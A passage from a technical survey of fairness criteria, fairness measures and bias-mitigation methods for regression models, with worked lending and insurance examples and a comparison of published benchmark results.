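| 70 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Full demographic parity requires equal shares at every cut-off, which means that the predictions have the same distribution in every group:

P(f(X) ≤ z | A = 1) = P(f(X) ≤ z | A = 2) for every number z.

Each side is a distribution function, written F₁(z) or F₂(z), which gives the share of the group with predictions of at most z. The usual measure of a violation is the largest gap between the two functions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

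max over z of |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|.

In the example it is 1/3. At 70, for instance, F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 2/3.

Papers compute this gap in two ways. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) compares every pair of groups, which gives 1/3. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) compares each group with the whole population, which gives 1/6 if the groups are equal in size. If group 2 made up 10% of applicants, its gap under the second method would be 0.30 and group 1's would be 0.03. A reported gap of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

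The largest gap also does not reflect how far apart the predictions are. If the model predicted 39, 50 and 61 in group 2, the gap would still be 1/3, although the groups would be almost identical. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives as the area between the two distribution functions, does reflect this. For groups of equal size, it is the average difference between predictions of the same rank in each group. That is (20 + 0 + 20)/3 = 13.3, or about $13,300, for the original predictions, but only about $670 for the changed ones. The distance falls by a factor of 20 while the largest gap stays the same, even though *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) calls the two measures "rather similar" because each bounds the other within a constant factor.

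Adding up differences over all cut-offs can hide a large difference at the cut-off actually used. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) uses such a sum, called Statistical Parity AUC. Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the ratio of selection rates over every share of candidates an employer might select, with 0.8 as a possible minimum. In the example, group 1's average ratio is 0.83, which passes, but a lender that took only the top sixth of applicants would select nobody from group 1.

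Full parity suits a score that many organizations will use with their own cut-offs. Agarwal and colleagues note that if a score satisfies full parity, so does any yes-or-no rule that applies a single cut-off to that score. Full parity also suits cases where the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, because it doesn't use those outcomes.

The main objection to full parity, as with yes-or-no decisions, is that it can rule out a perfect predictor. If the six applicants can afford exactly what the model predicts, the model makes no errors but still has a gap of 1/3. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* proves a lower limit on error under parity. When outcomes are perfectly predictable, the average errors of the two groups must add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their outcomes, which is 13.3 here. Predicting 30, 50 and 70 in both groups reaches this limit, with an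 average error of 6.7 in each.

### Mean demographic parity

Mean demographic parity only requires E[f(X) | A = a], the average prediction in group a, to be the same for every group. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) distinguishes weak from strong demographic parity in a similar way. According to *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), most earlier work measures violations by the difference or ratio of two groups' averages. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, use a measure that works for any number of groups:

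DPVar = Var(E[f(X) | A]).

To compute DPVar, a lender replaces each prediction with the average for that person's group and takes the variance of the results. In the example, every value becomes 50, so DPVar is zero.

DPVar can be low even when a small group's average is far from everyone else's. With two groups that make up shares p and 1 − p of the population, DPVar is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between their averages. If the averages are 40 and 60, DPVar is 100 when the groups are equal in size, 36 when one of them is 10% of the population, and about 4 when it is 1%. The gap between the averages is 20 in every case, so a comparison should also report the averages.

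DPVar is most useful when the sensitive attribute is a number, such as age, or several numbers, because there are then no groups to average over. Petrulionyte and colleagues train another model to predict f(X) from A, fitting it on one part of the evaluation data and computing the variance on another. They used this to measure parity across American communities, each described by ten percentages for race, age, immigration and English proficiency. They acknowledge that the estimate becomes difficult when A has many dimensions.

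Mean parity is suitable when the harm is that one group gets less on average. Petrulionyte and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends lower-paid jobs to some demographic profiles. Full parity would also require the recommendations to be equally varied in every group, which could make them less useful if people differ in how much they want flexible hours or remote work. But mean parity doesn't limit differences in spread, and the example of six applicants shows that such differences can determine who gets anything. Mean parity can also rule out a perfect predictor if the true averages differ.

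### Bounded group loss

Neither form of parity uses the true outcomes. Bounded group loss, which Agarwal and colleagues define, concerns only how wrong the predictions are:

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a.

The loss ℓ might be the absolute error |Y − f(X)| or the squared error, and ζ is the largest average loss that the lender will accept. Suppose that ζ is 10 and the loss is the absolute error. If the true amounts are 40, 50 and 60 in group 1, and 20, 50 and 80 in group 2, three possible models compare as follows:

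| Predictions | Largest gap between distributions | Average error, group 1 | Average error, group 2 | Bounded group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true amounts | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | met |
| 50 for everyone | 0 | 6.7 | 20 | not met |
| 30, 50 and 70 in both groups | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | met |

Predicting the true amounts meets bounded group loss but fails full parity, while predicting 50 for everyone does the reverse. Whether predictions meet bounded group loss also depends on the true amounts. If the people in group 2 could actually afford 40, 50 and 60, predicting 20, 50 and 80 for them would give an average error of 13.3, which is over the limit, but the gap between the distributions of predictions would still be 1/3.

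This criterion suits cases where a bad prediction is itself the harm. Agarwal and colleagues mention speech and face recognition, and a medical dose or a property valuation would also fit. They prefer limiting each group's error to requiring equal errors, because equality can force a model to level down, getting worse for every group to match the one that is hardest to predict. If no model can meet the limit for some group, the lender needs more data about that group or more informative features.

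Average absolute error doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. If a tax office values every house in one district $10,000 too high and every house in another $10,000 too low, both districts have the same average absolute error, but only the first overpays.

Average error hides where the mistakes occur. *Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) describes a financial firm whose risk scores have the same average error in two groups. In the disadvantaged group, however, the errors are much larger for high-risk clients, whom the firm most needs to identify. Averages over broad groups can mislead too. When Germino and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict COMPAS risk scores, the overall difference in error between racial groups was close to zero, but the difference among women was clear. Their measure compares the best- and worst-predicted combinations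 of attributes and gives more weight to outcomes that an expert marks as important. Without an expert, it treats extreme outcomes as important, which won't be right for every task.

### Separation

Separation is the general form of equalized odds. For example, if two groups of drivers will cost an insurer the same amount, it should quote them the same range of premiums. Xi and Yu prefer separation to demographic parity because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. They also argue that it penalizes the "laziness" that parity allows, but this is only partly true, since a model that predicts 50 for everyone satisfies separation exactly. A lender that uses separation must trust the recorded outcomes, which Xi and Yu explicitly assume are accurate and fair.

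The practical difficulty is to compare people with the same outcome when hardly any two people have one. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, start from a density ratio. With the groups labelled 0 and 1, it is

P(f(X) | A = 1, Y) / P(f(X) | A = 0, Y),

and separation holds if this equals 1 everywhere. Estimating these densities directly is hard, so they use Bayes' theorem to turn the problem around and ask how well a classifier can guess someone's group. They train one classifier that sees only the outcome y, and another that sees both y and the model's prediction s. If ρ(1 | ...) is the probability that a classifier gives for group 1, the average ratio over n people is

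(1/n) Σᵢ [ρ(1 | yᵢ, sᵢ) / (1 − ρ(1 | yᵢ, sᵢ))] × [(1 − ρ(1 | yᵢ)) / ρ(1 | yᵢ)].

Suppose the outcome is unrelated to the group, so the first classifier always gives 50%. Adding the model's prediction changes this to 80% for half of the people and 20% for the rest. The ratios are then 4 and 0.25, which average about 2.1.

Their alternative is conditional mutual information, the amount that the prediction reveals about the group beyond what the outcome already reveals. They estimate it as

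I = (1/n) Σᵢ log[ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, sᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)],

where aᵢ is the person's actual group, and divide it by H = −(1/n) Σᵢ log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ), the uncertainty about the group when only the outcome is known. The result runs from 0 (separation holds) to 1 (the prediction and outcome together reveal everyone's group). In the same example it is 0.28.

Leaving y out of both formulas gives measures of full demographic parity. Swapping y and s gives measures of a third criterion, sufficiency, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same distribution of outcomes in every group.

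Steinberg and colleagues tested the measures on 1,000 simulated people, 70% of them in one group. "Information" in the table means normalised mutual information.

| How the groups differ | Parity: ratio | Parity: information | Separation: ratio | Separation: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 1.03 | −0.003 | 1.02 | −0.006 |
| average prediction | 4.49 | 0.271 | 9.71 | 0.890 |
| average outcome | 1.01 | −0.015 | 6.36 | 0.841 |
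| spread of predictions | 1.17 | 0.082 | 1.73 | 0.324 |

The small negative values are estimation errors. When only the average outcome differs, the predictions satisfy parity but violate separation badly. When only the spread differs, the information measure still detects it. Simpler measures based on averages can miss a difference in spread, as Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) warn. Their paper, *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, adapts the information measure for use during training.

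Mutual information is usually a better choice than the ratio. It has a natural maximum and handles any number of groups at once, whereas the ratio needs a separate calculation for each pair. Xi and Yu extend mutual information to attributes such as age by replacing the classifiers with regression models.

### How a classifier can get the answer wrong

Both measures depend on the quality of their classifiers. Steinberg and colleagues warn that a poor classifier makes a model look fair, and that cross-validation can't easily distinguish a poor classifier from a fair model. The six applicants are an extreme case. Plain logistic regression can only learn that one group becomes more likely as the prediction rises. Both groups are symmetrical around 50, so it would give everyone a probability of 50%, producing a parity ratio of 1 and mutual information of zero. But four of the six predictions identify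 the group with certainty, and the true normalised mutual information is 2/3. Steinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using a non-linear version of logistic regression.

The ratio can also be far too high, because a few people can dominate the average. If the groups are equal in size and a classifier's probability for one person rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, that person's ratio rises from 999 to 9,999. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, found this in predictions of crime rates in American communities. For 112 communities, the classifier's probability was above 0.999. Capping the probabilities changed the parity ratio enormously:

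| Highest probability allowed | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| no cap | 79.78 |
| 0.999 | 46.17 |
| 0.99 | 8.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 |

The strictest cap gives an average ratio below 1, which is impossible for the true average. Mutual information is less affected by this problem because it uses logarithms, but Almajed and colleagues tested only the ratios.

### Do different estimators rank models the same way?

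A researcher comparing mitigation methods mostly needs to know which model is fairer, so wrong values would matter less if the ranking were right. In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) tested the rankings with 22 regression models on each of three tasks, predicting law students' grades, crime rates and insurance costs. They scored every model with four measures of demographic parity and two of separation. In the 2025 study they kept the density ratio but replaced the logistic regression used to estimate it. The table gives rank correlations from both studies, where 1 means two measures rank the models identically and a negative value means they tend to rank them in opposite orders. The Rényi correlation is the highest correlation achievable by transforming the prediction and the group.

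| Measures compared | Law school | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: gap from the population, gap between groups | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Parity: gap between groups, Rényi correlation | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Parity: gap between groups, density ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Parity: Rényi correlation, density ratio | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Separation: density ratio, a rival measure | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.17 |
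| Parity ratio: logistic regression, Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| Parity ratio: logistic regression, polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |

The two gaps between distribution functions agree closely, but this is weak evidence that either is reliable, because with two groups one gap is a multiple of the other, apart from rounding. The disagreements between the gaps, the Rényi correlation and the density ratio are also less worrying than they seem. These measures share the same definition of perfect parity but weight departures from it differently, so they could rank models differently even with unlimited data.

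The last two rows are more worrying because they compare estimates of the same quantity. On the insurance data, switching from logistic regression to a Gaussian kernel, which lets the classifier learn curved relationships, tends to reverse the ranking. A researcher could make a mitigation method look better or worse by changing a classifier that isn't part of the method.

Almajed and colleagues then simulated 40 datasets in which they knew the true parity ratio. Each had 500 people per group, and the groups' averages were between 0 and 3.9 standard deviations apart. When the groups overlapped a lot, every classifier ranked the datasets well. When the averages were at least 3 standard deviations apart, the rank correlation with the true ratio was 0.96 for logistic regression, 0.85 for the Gaussian kernel and −0.21 for the polynomial kernel. The simulation favours logistic regression, however,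 because both groups had normal distributions with the same spread, which is the case that plain logistic regression describes correctly. It would do badly on groups that differ only in spread, like those in the six-applicant example.

The choice of measure also affects published comparisons of methods. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) scored the same predictions of crime rates with three fairness measures. Under strong mitigation, two rival methods beat one of the paper's own on the Rényi correlation, but the margin was much smaller on the other two measures.

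### Testing whether a gap is due to chance

None of these measures shows by itself whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. As with selection rates, sampling noise inflates the measured gap. For two groups of 100 people drawn from the same distribution, the largest gap between their empirical distribution functions averages about 0.12.

*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) proposes a test for criteria that compare group averages, such as mean parity or equal average error. The test finds the smallest change to the data that would make the model satisfy the criterion, then checks whether that change is larger than sampling noise would explain. The paper compares it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see what gaps arise by chance. In simulations of mean parity with linear regression,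 the new test raised fewer false alarms and took 2.7 seconds instead of 36. The permutation test was slightly better at finding real gaps in small samples, but the two were equally good in samples of more than about 130 people.

They also predicted the final grades, out of 20, of Portuguese secondary-school students with six models. In mathematics, the average predictions for girls and boys differed by at most 0.17 points, and no difference was significant. In Portuguese, the difference was significant for all six models. Five predicted grades 0.25 to 0.38 points higher for girls, but the sixth predicted grades 0.07 points lower for girls, with a p-value of 0.01. A significant gap can therefore be tiny, and it can go in either direction.

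Another of their examples, house prices in 506 areas of Boston, gives p-values as small as 10⁻¹²⁷ for the difference in squared error between more and less polluted areas. Values this small are hard to believe with so few areas, and may come from the test's large-sample approximation. The test also can't detect differences in spread when it compares average predictions, so the predictions for the six applicants would pass.

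### What to report for a regression model

Almajed and colleagues advise researchers to use several fairness measures, but researchers should still choose the main one in advance. The weaknesses above suggest reporting at least the following on held-out data:

- the size of each group, with the average and spread of its predictions, and preferably a plot of the distribution functions
- the largest gap between the distributions, stating whether it compares pairs of groups or each group with the population, and the Wasserstein distance in the units of the prediction
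- selection rates at any cut-off that someone will actually apply
- each group's average absolute error and average signed error, overall and for the outcomes where mistakes do the most harm
- for separation, the mutual information from at least two kinds of classifier, one of them non-linear, with any cap on their probabilities
- the same fairness measures after shuffling the group labels, which shows how large a gap noise alone produces
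- the errors and fairness measures of a model that predicts the same number for everyone

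## Mitigation methods for regression and how they compare

All three families include methods for regression, but researchers have studied these much less than methods for classifiers. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) still found little work on bias in regression problems. The existing methods also target different fairness criteria, so a lender has to know what each method equalizes to interpret its accuracy.

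### Pre-processing: removing linear correlation

The simplest method regresses each feature on the sensitive attribute and keeps the part that the regression can't explain. Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, give the formula

x′ = x − αs(sᵀs)⁻¹sᵀx.

Here x contains each person's value for one feature, s contains each person's sensitive attribute value minus the average, and α ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (full removal).

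Suppose that half of the applicants are men, and that incomes average $60,000 for men and $50,000 for women. With α = 1, the method subtracts $5,000 from every man's income and adds $5,000 to every woman's. Once every feature has the same average in both groups, a linear model that uses only these features has the same average prediction for both, so it satisfies mean demographic parity on the training data.

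The method doesn't remove differences in spread between groups. If a feature takes the values 40, 50 and 60 in group 1 and 20, 50 and 80 in group 2, its correlation with the group is zero, so the method leaves it unchanged. Boosted trees could still use that feature to treat the groups differently. The lender also needs to know each new applicant's group to transform the features.

### Pre-processing: FairReweighing

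Reweighing estimates its weights by counting the rows with each combination of group and label, which doesn't work for exact loan amounts. In FairReweighing, Xi and Yu replace the probabilities in its formula with densities:

w(a, y) = ρ(a)ρ(y) / ρ(a, y).

One version estimates a density by counting the people within a fixed distance of each point. The other, kernel density estimation, puts a small bell curve on every data point and adds up the curves. Both also work with a numeric sensitive attribute, such as age, or with several sensitive attributes.

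Xi and Yu proved that a model trained with these weights satisfies separation on its training data if the features are independent of the group among people with the same outcome. Under this assumption, any model that uses only those features satisfies separation even without the weights. The proof needs the weights only because the group is also an input to the model, and weighting ensures that the group doesn't help predict the outcome. Real features will often violate the assumption, so the evidence for FairReweighing has to come from its experiments.

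### In-processing: convex penalties

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, add a fairness penalty to linear and logistic regression. It compares every person i in group 1 with every person j in group 2. The individual version is

(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and d is large when two people have similar true outcomes and small when they don't. The group version squares the total instead of each difference:

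[(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))]².

Suppose one man and one woman can each afford $30,000, and another man and woman $70,000 each. The model predicts $10,000 too much for the first man, $10,000 too little for the second man, and the right amount for both women. If d is 1 for equal outcomes and 0 otherwise, the differences between the men's and women's predictions cancel and the group penalty is zero. The individual penalty, in thousands of dollars squared, is (100 + 100)/4 = 50.

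Both penalties are convex for linear models, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This is an advantage over adversarial debiasing, but it doesn't hold for neural networks or trees.

### In-processing: the reductions for regression

Full demographic parity limits the gap at every possible cut-off, which requires infinitely many constraints. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues make the problem finite by scaling outcomes to run from 0 to 1 and using a grid of N cut-offs. The regression then becomes N yes-or-no decisions about each person, one for each cut-off z, on whether the prediction should be at least z.

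If the loss is half the squared error, answering "yes" costs z − y for a person with true outcome y, apart from rounding. Suppose that there are four cut-offs and y is 0.6:

| Cut-off z | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of predicting at least z | −0.35 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Cost after a fairness adjustment at 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Without the adjustment, the answers with the lowest loss are "yes" at the 0.25 and 0.5 cut-offs and "no" at the others, so the best prediction lies between 0.5 and 0.75. If too many people in this person's group have predictions above 0.5, the exponentiated gradient algorithm raises the loss for answering "yes" at 0.5. An increase of 0.2 moves the best prediction to between 0.25 and 0.5.

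This version copies each person's data once for each of the N cut-offs, so 10,000 people and 40 cut-offs produce 400,000 training examples. A faster version finds each person's best adjusted prediction and fits an ordinary least-squares regression to those predictions. The faster version is a heuristic because replacing the adjusted costs with a squared error loses information about them. Both versions return a random mixture of models, as the reduction for classifiers does.

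Bounded group loss requires no cut-offs, because the constraint uses the same loss as the objective. The algorithm just gives each person in group a the weight

1/n + λₐ/nₐ,

where n is the total number of people, nₐ is the size of the group, and λₐ is the current price of exceeding the error limit. With 80 people in group 1, 20 in group 2, and prices of 0 and 0.5, the weights are 0.01 and 0.035. An error in group 2 then counts 3.5 times as much. The limit may be impossible to meet, in which case the algorithm returns no model.

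### In-processing: the bilevel method for mean parity

In July 2026, Petrulionyte and colleagues published a method for mean parity that handles sensitive attributes made up of one or more numbers. It minimizes the mean squared error plus α times DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute. These averages change whenever the model changes, so the method alternates between two steps:

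1. A secondary model h learns to predict the main model's output from the sensitive attribute alone.
2. The main model takes a training step that lowers its own error and flattens the averages that h has learned.

The problem is "bilevel" because fitting h is an optimization inside a larger one. The gradient for the second step is

2E[(f(X) − Y)∇f(X)] + 2αE[(h(A) − μ)∇f(X)],

where μ is the average of h(A). Suppose that α is 1 and the model predicts 60 for someone whose true outcome is 62. The accuracy term contributes 60 − 62 = −2, which would push the prediction up. If people with the same sensitive attribute have an average prediction of 60 and the overall average is 50, the fairness term contributes +10. The total is 8, so this person's data push the prediction down.

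One solver, FBO, uses this formula directly. The other, ITD, also tracks how h would change over several training steps, which takes more time and memory. Neither solver needs the sensitive attribute at prediction time.

### Post-processing: the Wasserstein barycentre

In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues satisfy full parity by adjusting the predictions of a finished model. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes the procedure in three steps:

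1. Estimate the distribution of predictions in each group.
2. Find the single distribution that is closest to all of them, called their barycentre.
3. Move each group's predictions to that distribution, changing them as little as possible.

For a person with features x in group a, the new prediction is

g(x, a) = Σ_b p_b Q_b(Fₐ(f(x, a))).

Fₐ gives the person's rank within their own group, Q_b gives the prediction at the same rank in group b, and p_b is group b's share of the population. The disparate impact remover transforms features in a similar way.

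In the example of six applicants from the previous section, with groups of equal size, this means averaging the two predictions at each rank:

| Rank | Group 1 | Group 2 | New prediction in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Highest | 60 | 80 | 70 |

Four of the six predictions move by 10, so the average squared change is 400/6 = 66.7. If the original predictions were the true conditional means (the best possible predictions from the features and the group), the mean squared error rises by exactly this amount. No other predictor that satisfies full parity raises the error by less. Predicting 50 for everyone also satisfies full parity, but raises the error by 333.3.

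When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's predictions move further. If group 1 is 80% of the population, the new predictions are 36, 50 and 64. The lowest and highest predictions move by 4 in group 1 and by 16 in group 2, and the mean squared error rises by 42.7.

A lender could also make only half of the adjustment. With groups of equal size, the predictions would be 35, 50 and 65 in group 1, and 25, 50 and 75 in group 2. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups would fall by half, from 13.3 to 6.7, and the mean squared error would rise by 16.7, a quarter of the increase from the full adjustment. But the largest gap between the distribution functions would still be 1/3.

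#### What the adjustment requires

The adjustment needs no true outcomes, so the lender can fit it on applicants whose repayment it never observed. It preserves the order of predictions within each group and adds a tiny random amount to each prediction to break ties. Chzhen and colleagues proved that, for any original model, the expected gap between two groups' distribution functions is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the size of the smaller group's sample. This limit is 0.19 for 1,000 people and 0.06 for 10,000.

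*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) gives a broader theoretical argument for this approach. If an ordinary regression method has the best possible worst-case error, post-processing can turn it into a fair method with the same property. This suggests improving the ordinary model first, as with Cruz and Hardt's thresholds. The lower limit on error in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* still applies, because it covers every method that reaches full parity.

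Parity changes what individuals pay or receive, which may be hard to justify to those who lose. *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (2021) explores pricing rules that raise no customer's price. The simplest keeps the old price wherever the fair model would charge more, but this can undo the improvement in fairness. If the six predictions above were insurance premiums, cancelling every increase would give 30, 50 and 60 in group 1, and 20, 50 and 70 in group 2. Total revenue would fall from 300 to 280, and the largest gap would still be 1/3.

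### Post-processing: averaging out the group

Insurers also use a method that targets none of the criteria in the previous section. Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, use it as their example of post-processing. The insurer trains a model μ(z, s) that includes the sensitive attribute s, then averages it out with fixed weights:

μ*(z) = Σₛ μ(z, s)P*(s).

Suppose the expected claims for a powerful car are €500 for men and €400 for women, and those for a small car are €300 and €200. There are equally many men and women, 90% of the men drive powerful cars, and 90% of the women drive small ones. A model that leaves out sex would charge €490 for a powerful car and €210 for a small one, because the type of car is partly a proxy for sex. Averaging the expected claims of men and women with equal weights gives €450 and €250, so the difference between the two prices is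 the €200 that the car itself accounts for.

Men would still pay €430 on average and women €270, so demographic parity fails. Moriah and colleagues tried a weighted average of this kind on real premiums and found that the premiums depended on sex about as much as before. The method suits an insurer that wants to stop using sex through proxies but accepts different averages for men and women. The insurer doesn't need to know a new customer's sex to apply it.

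### The datasets behind the experiments

Two public datasets appear in most of this literature. Communities and Crime is used to predict the rate of violent crime in 1,994 American communities, and Law School is used to predict the grades of about 20,000 students. Almajed and colleagues also used a public dataset of insurance costs, and Chzhen and colleagues used final grades for 649 Portuguese students.

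The crime data are a weak basis for claims about people, since each row is a town or city and the outcome is recorded crime. Results from different papers also can't be combined into one ranking, because the papers define the sensitive attribute differently and report different errors even without mitigation. Agarwal and colleagues compared communities with and without a white majority, Chzhen and colleagues divided them by the percentage of Black residents, and Petrulionyte and colleagues used ten percentages at once. Unmitigated linear regression on the crime data has a mean squared error of 0.020 in Xi and Yu's paper, while the regularized version that Chzhen and colleagues used has an error of 0.033.

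### Early tests of the reductions

In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues tested their reduction for full parity on the Law School, Communities and Crime, and Adult datasets, and on smaller samples of Law School and Adult. They used 40 cut-offs and trained on half of each dataset.

On tasks with numerical outcomes, the reduction did better than a linear model uncorrelated with the sensitive attribute. On Adult, which has yes-or-no labels, the older reduction for classifiers did slightly better, and the difference was significant on the full dataset. Boosted trees overfitted the small datasets badly, so Agarwal and colleagues reported them only on the two large ones. They didn't test the reduction for bounded group loss.

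### Barycentres against in-processing

Chzhen and colleagues compared the barycentre with five in-processing methods on five datasets, using 30 random splits. The table gives their results for random forests. "Error" is the mean squared error, and "gap" is the largest distance between the groups' distribution functions. NLSY is a survey of young Americans, and the university data are confidential.

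| Dataset | No mitigation: error, gap | Reduction: error, gap | Barycentre: error, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| Law School | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| NLSY grades | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| Portuguese students | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| University grades | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

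The barycentre always had a smaller gap and a larger error than the reduction. On average, its gap was 53% smaller and its error about 12% higher. Chzhen and colleagues emphasize that the relative gain in fairness exceeds the relative loss in accuracy, but this doesn't show that the barycentre is better, since some of the gaps it halved were already tiny.

As in the studies that Cruz and Hardt criticized, the post-processing method targeted exact parity, while the other methods could leave a gap. The tuning rule reinforced this difference. For each method, the rule was to use the setting with the smallest gap among those whose error was within about 10% of the lowest.

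The two methods can be compared roughly at the same gap by mixing predictions. On the crime data, using the original forest for a random 13% of communities and the barycentre for the rest would give a gap of at most 0.13, which is the reduction's gap. The error would be about 0.031, compared with the reduction's 0.029. By the same calculation, the reduction also does better on the other four datasets, although some of the differences are within the variation between splits. Moving every prediction part of the way to the barycentre should lose less accuracy than this random mixture, so a fair test would compare the whole trade-off curves.

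The Law School result is also odd, because closing an original gap of only 0.11 raised the error from 0.046 to 0.064. If the forest's predictions were close to the true conditional means, an increase of 0.018 would mean moving a typical prediction by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for two groups whose predictions were already similar. The choice of settings may explain part of the increase, but a lender shouldn't assume that its error will rise only by the theoretical minimum.

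### Tests of FairReweighing

Xi and Yu first tested FairReweighing on simulated data for 5,000 people, for which they knew the true densities. The conditional mutual information between the prediction and sex, which is zero under separation, fell from 0.157 to 0.008 with the true densities and to 0.016 or 0.017 with estimated ones. Estimating the densities therefore makes the method only slightly less effective, at least in simple data.

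They then ran linear regression on two real datasets with race as the sensitive attribute and averaged the results over 20 random splits. "Information" in the table is the same measure.

| Method | Law School: error | Law School: information | Crime: error | Crime: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Convex penalty (Berk and colleagues) | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
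| Reduction for parity | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Pairwise ranking constraint | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| FairReweighing, neighbours | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| FairReweighing, kernel | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

FairReweighing came closest to separation on both datasets, with error similar to the other methods. Xi and Yu report that it reduced their separation measures by an average of 71% compared with all other treatments. Compared with the strongest alternative, its better version reduced mutual information by 39% on Law School and 49% on the crime data.

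Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of the methods they compared with theirs was designed for separation. Steinberg and colleagues' training-time penalty, based on mutual information, would have been a stronger baseline. Race was also one of the model's inputs, at least on the Law School dataset, so part of the improvement may come from making the model ignore that column. Deleting the column would do the same. The table doesn't include a model without race, so readers can't tell how much the weights add beyond that.

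A test with neural networks on 5,500 photographs of faces, rated for attractiveness, was uninformative because the original models already nearly satisfied separation.

### Tests of the bilevel method

Petrulionyte and colleagues compared FBO and ITD with four other in-processing methods: adversarial debiasing, a linear version of the HSIC penalty, a penalty on how well a linear model can predict the output from the sensitive attribute, and GDP\*. GDP\* simplifies an older penalty on differences in average predictions. The older penalty evaluates 18 values of each attribute, so ten attributes would require 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, points. GDP\* avoids this by compressing the attributes to two dimensions.

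The first experiment was a simulation in which the average of one feature and the spread of another varied with the sensitive attribute. Mean parity restricts only the use of the first feature. FBO followed the ideal trade-off curve closely, ITD covered a shorter part of it, and none of the rival methods followed it. But the simulation made the first feature uncorrelated with the attribute, so the two linear penalties were bound to fail.

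#### The 21 selected tasks

The main benchmark started with 105 public regression tasks and kept 21. For each task, Petrulionyte and colleagues chose "sensitive" features that correlated with the outcome and with other features, then removed them from the inputs. The features aren't socially sensitive, so the results concern optimization and not actual discrimination. To stay in the benchmark, a task had to meet several conditions, including these:

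- At least 5,000 complete rows remained for the experiments.
- An ordinary model explained at least 10% of the variance in the outcome.
- The sensitive features explained at least 10% of the variance in that model's predictions.
- Removing the part of the predictions that depended on those features raised the mean squared error by at least 2% of the outcome's variance.

The last two conditions guarantee that every task has a gap to close and that closing it reduces accuracy. This makes sense for comparing methods, since a task without a trade-off can't show which method handles it better. Petrulionyte and colleagues also fixed the list before training any fairness method, so they couldn't drop tasks on which their own method did badly. But the benchmark can't show how often mean parity reduces accuracy in practice, because the selection removed the tasks where little accuracy is lost.

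Every method was run with 11 random seeds and compared under tight, medium and loose limits on DPVar. A method won if it had the lowest test error among those that met the limit on validation data. ITD won most often under all three limits. FBO came second under the tight and loose limits, and GDP\* narrowly beat it under the medium one. The bilevel methods achieved these results with only half as many labelled examples for learning the outcome as the other methods used.

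The number of wins doesn't show how large they were. A method could also win with a model whose DPVar exceeded the limit on the test data, because the rule doesn't require the winner to meet the limit there.

#### Communities and Crime

The second test used the ten demographic percentages of the crime data, 72 other features and five random splits. FBO, ITD and the linear HSIC method had the best trade-offs over most of the range. HSIC fits a linear model with an exact formula, and its whole search took 0.58 seconds. The median training time was 9.4 seconds for FBO, 46.6 for ITD and 111.3 for GDP\*.

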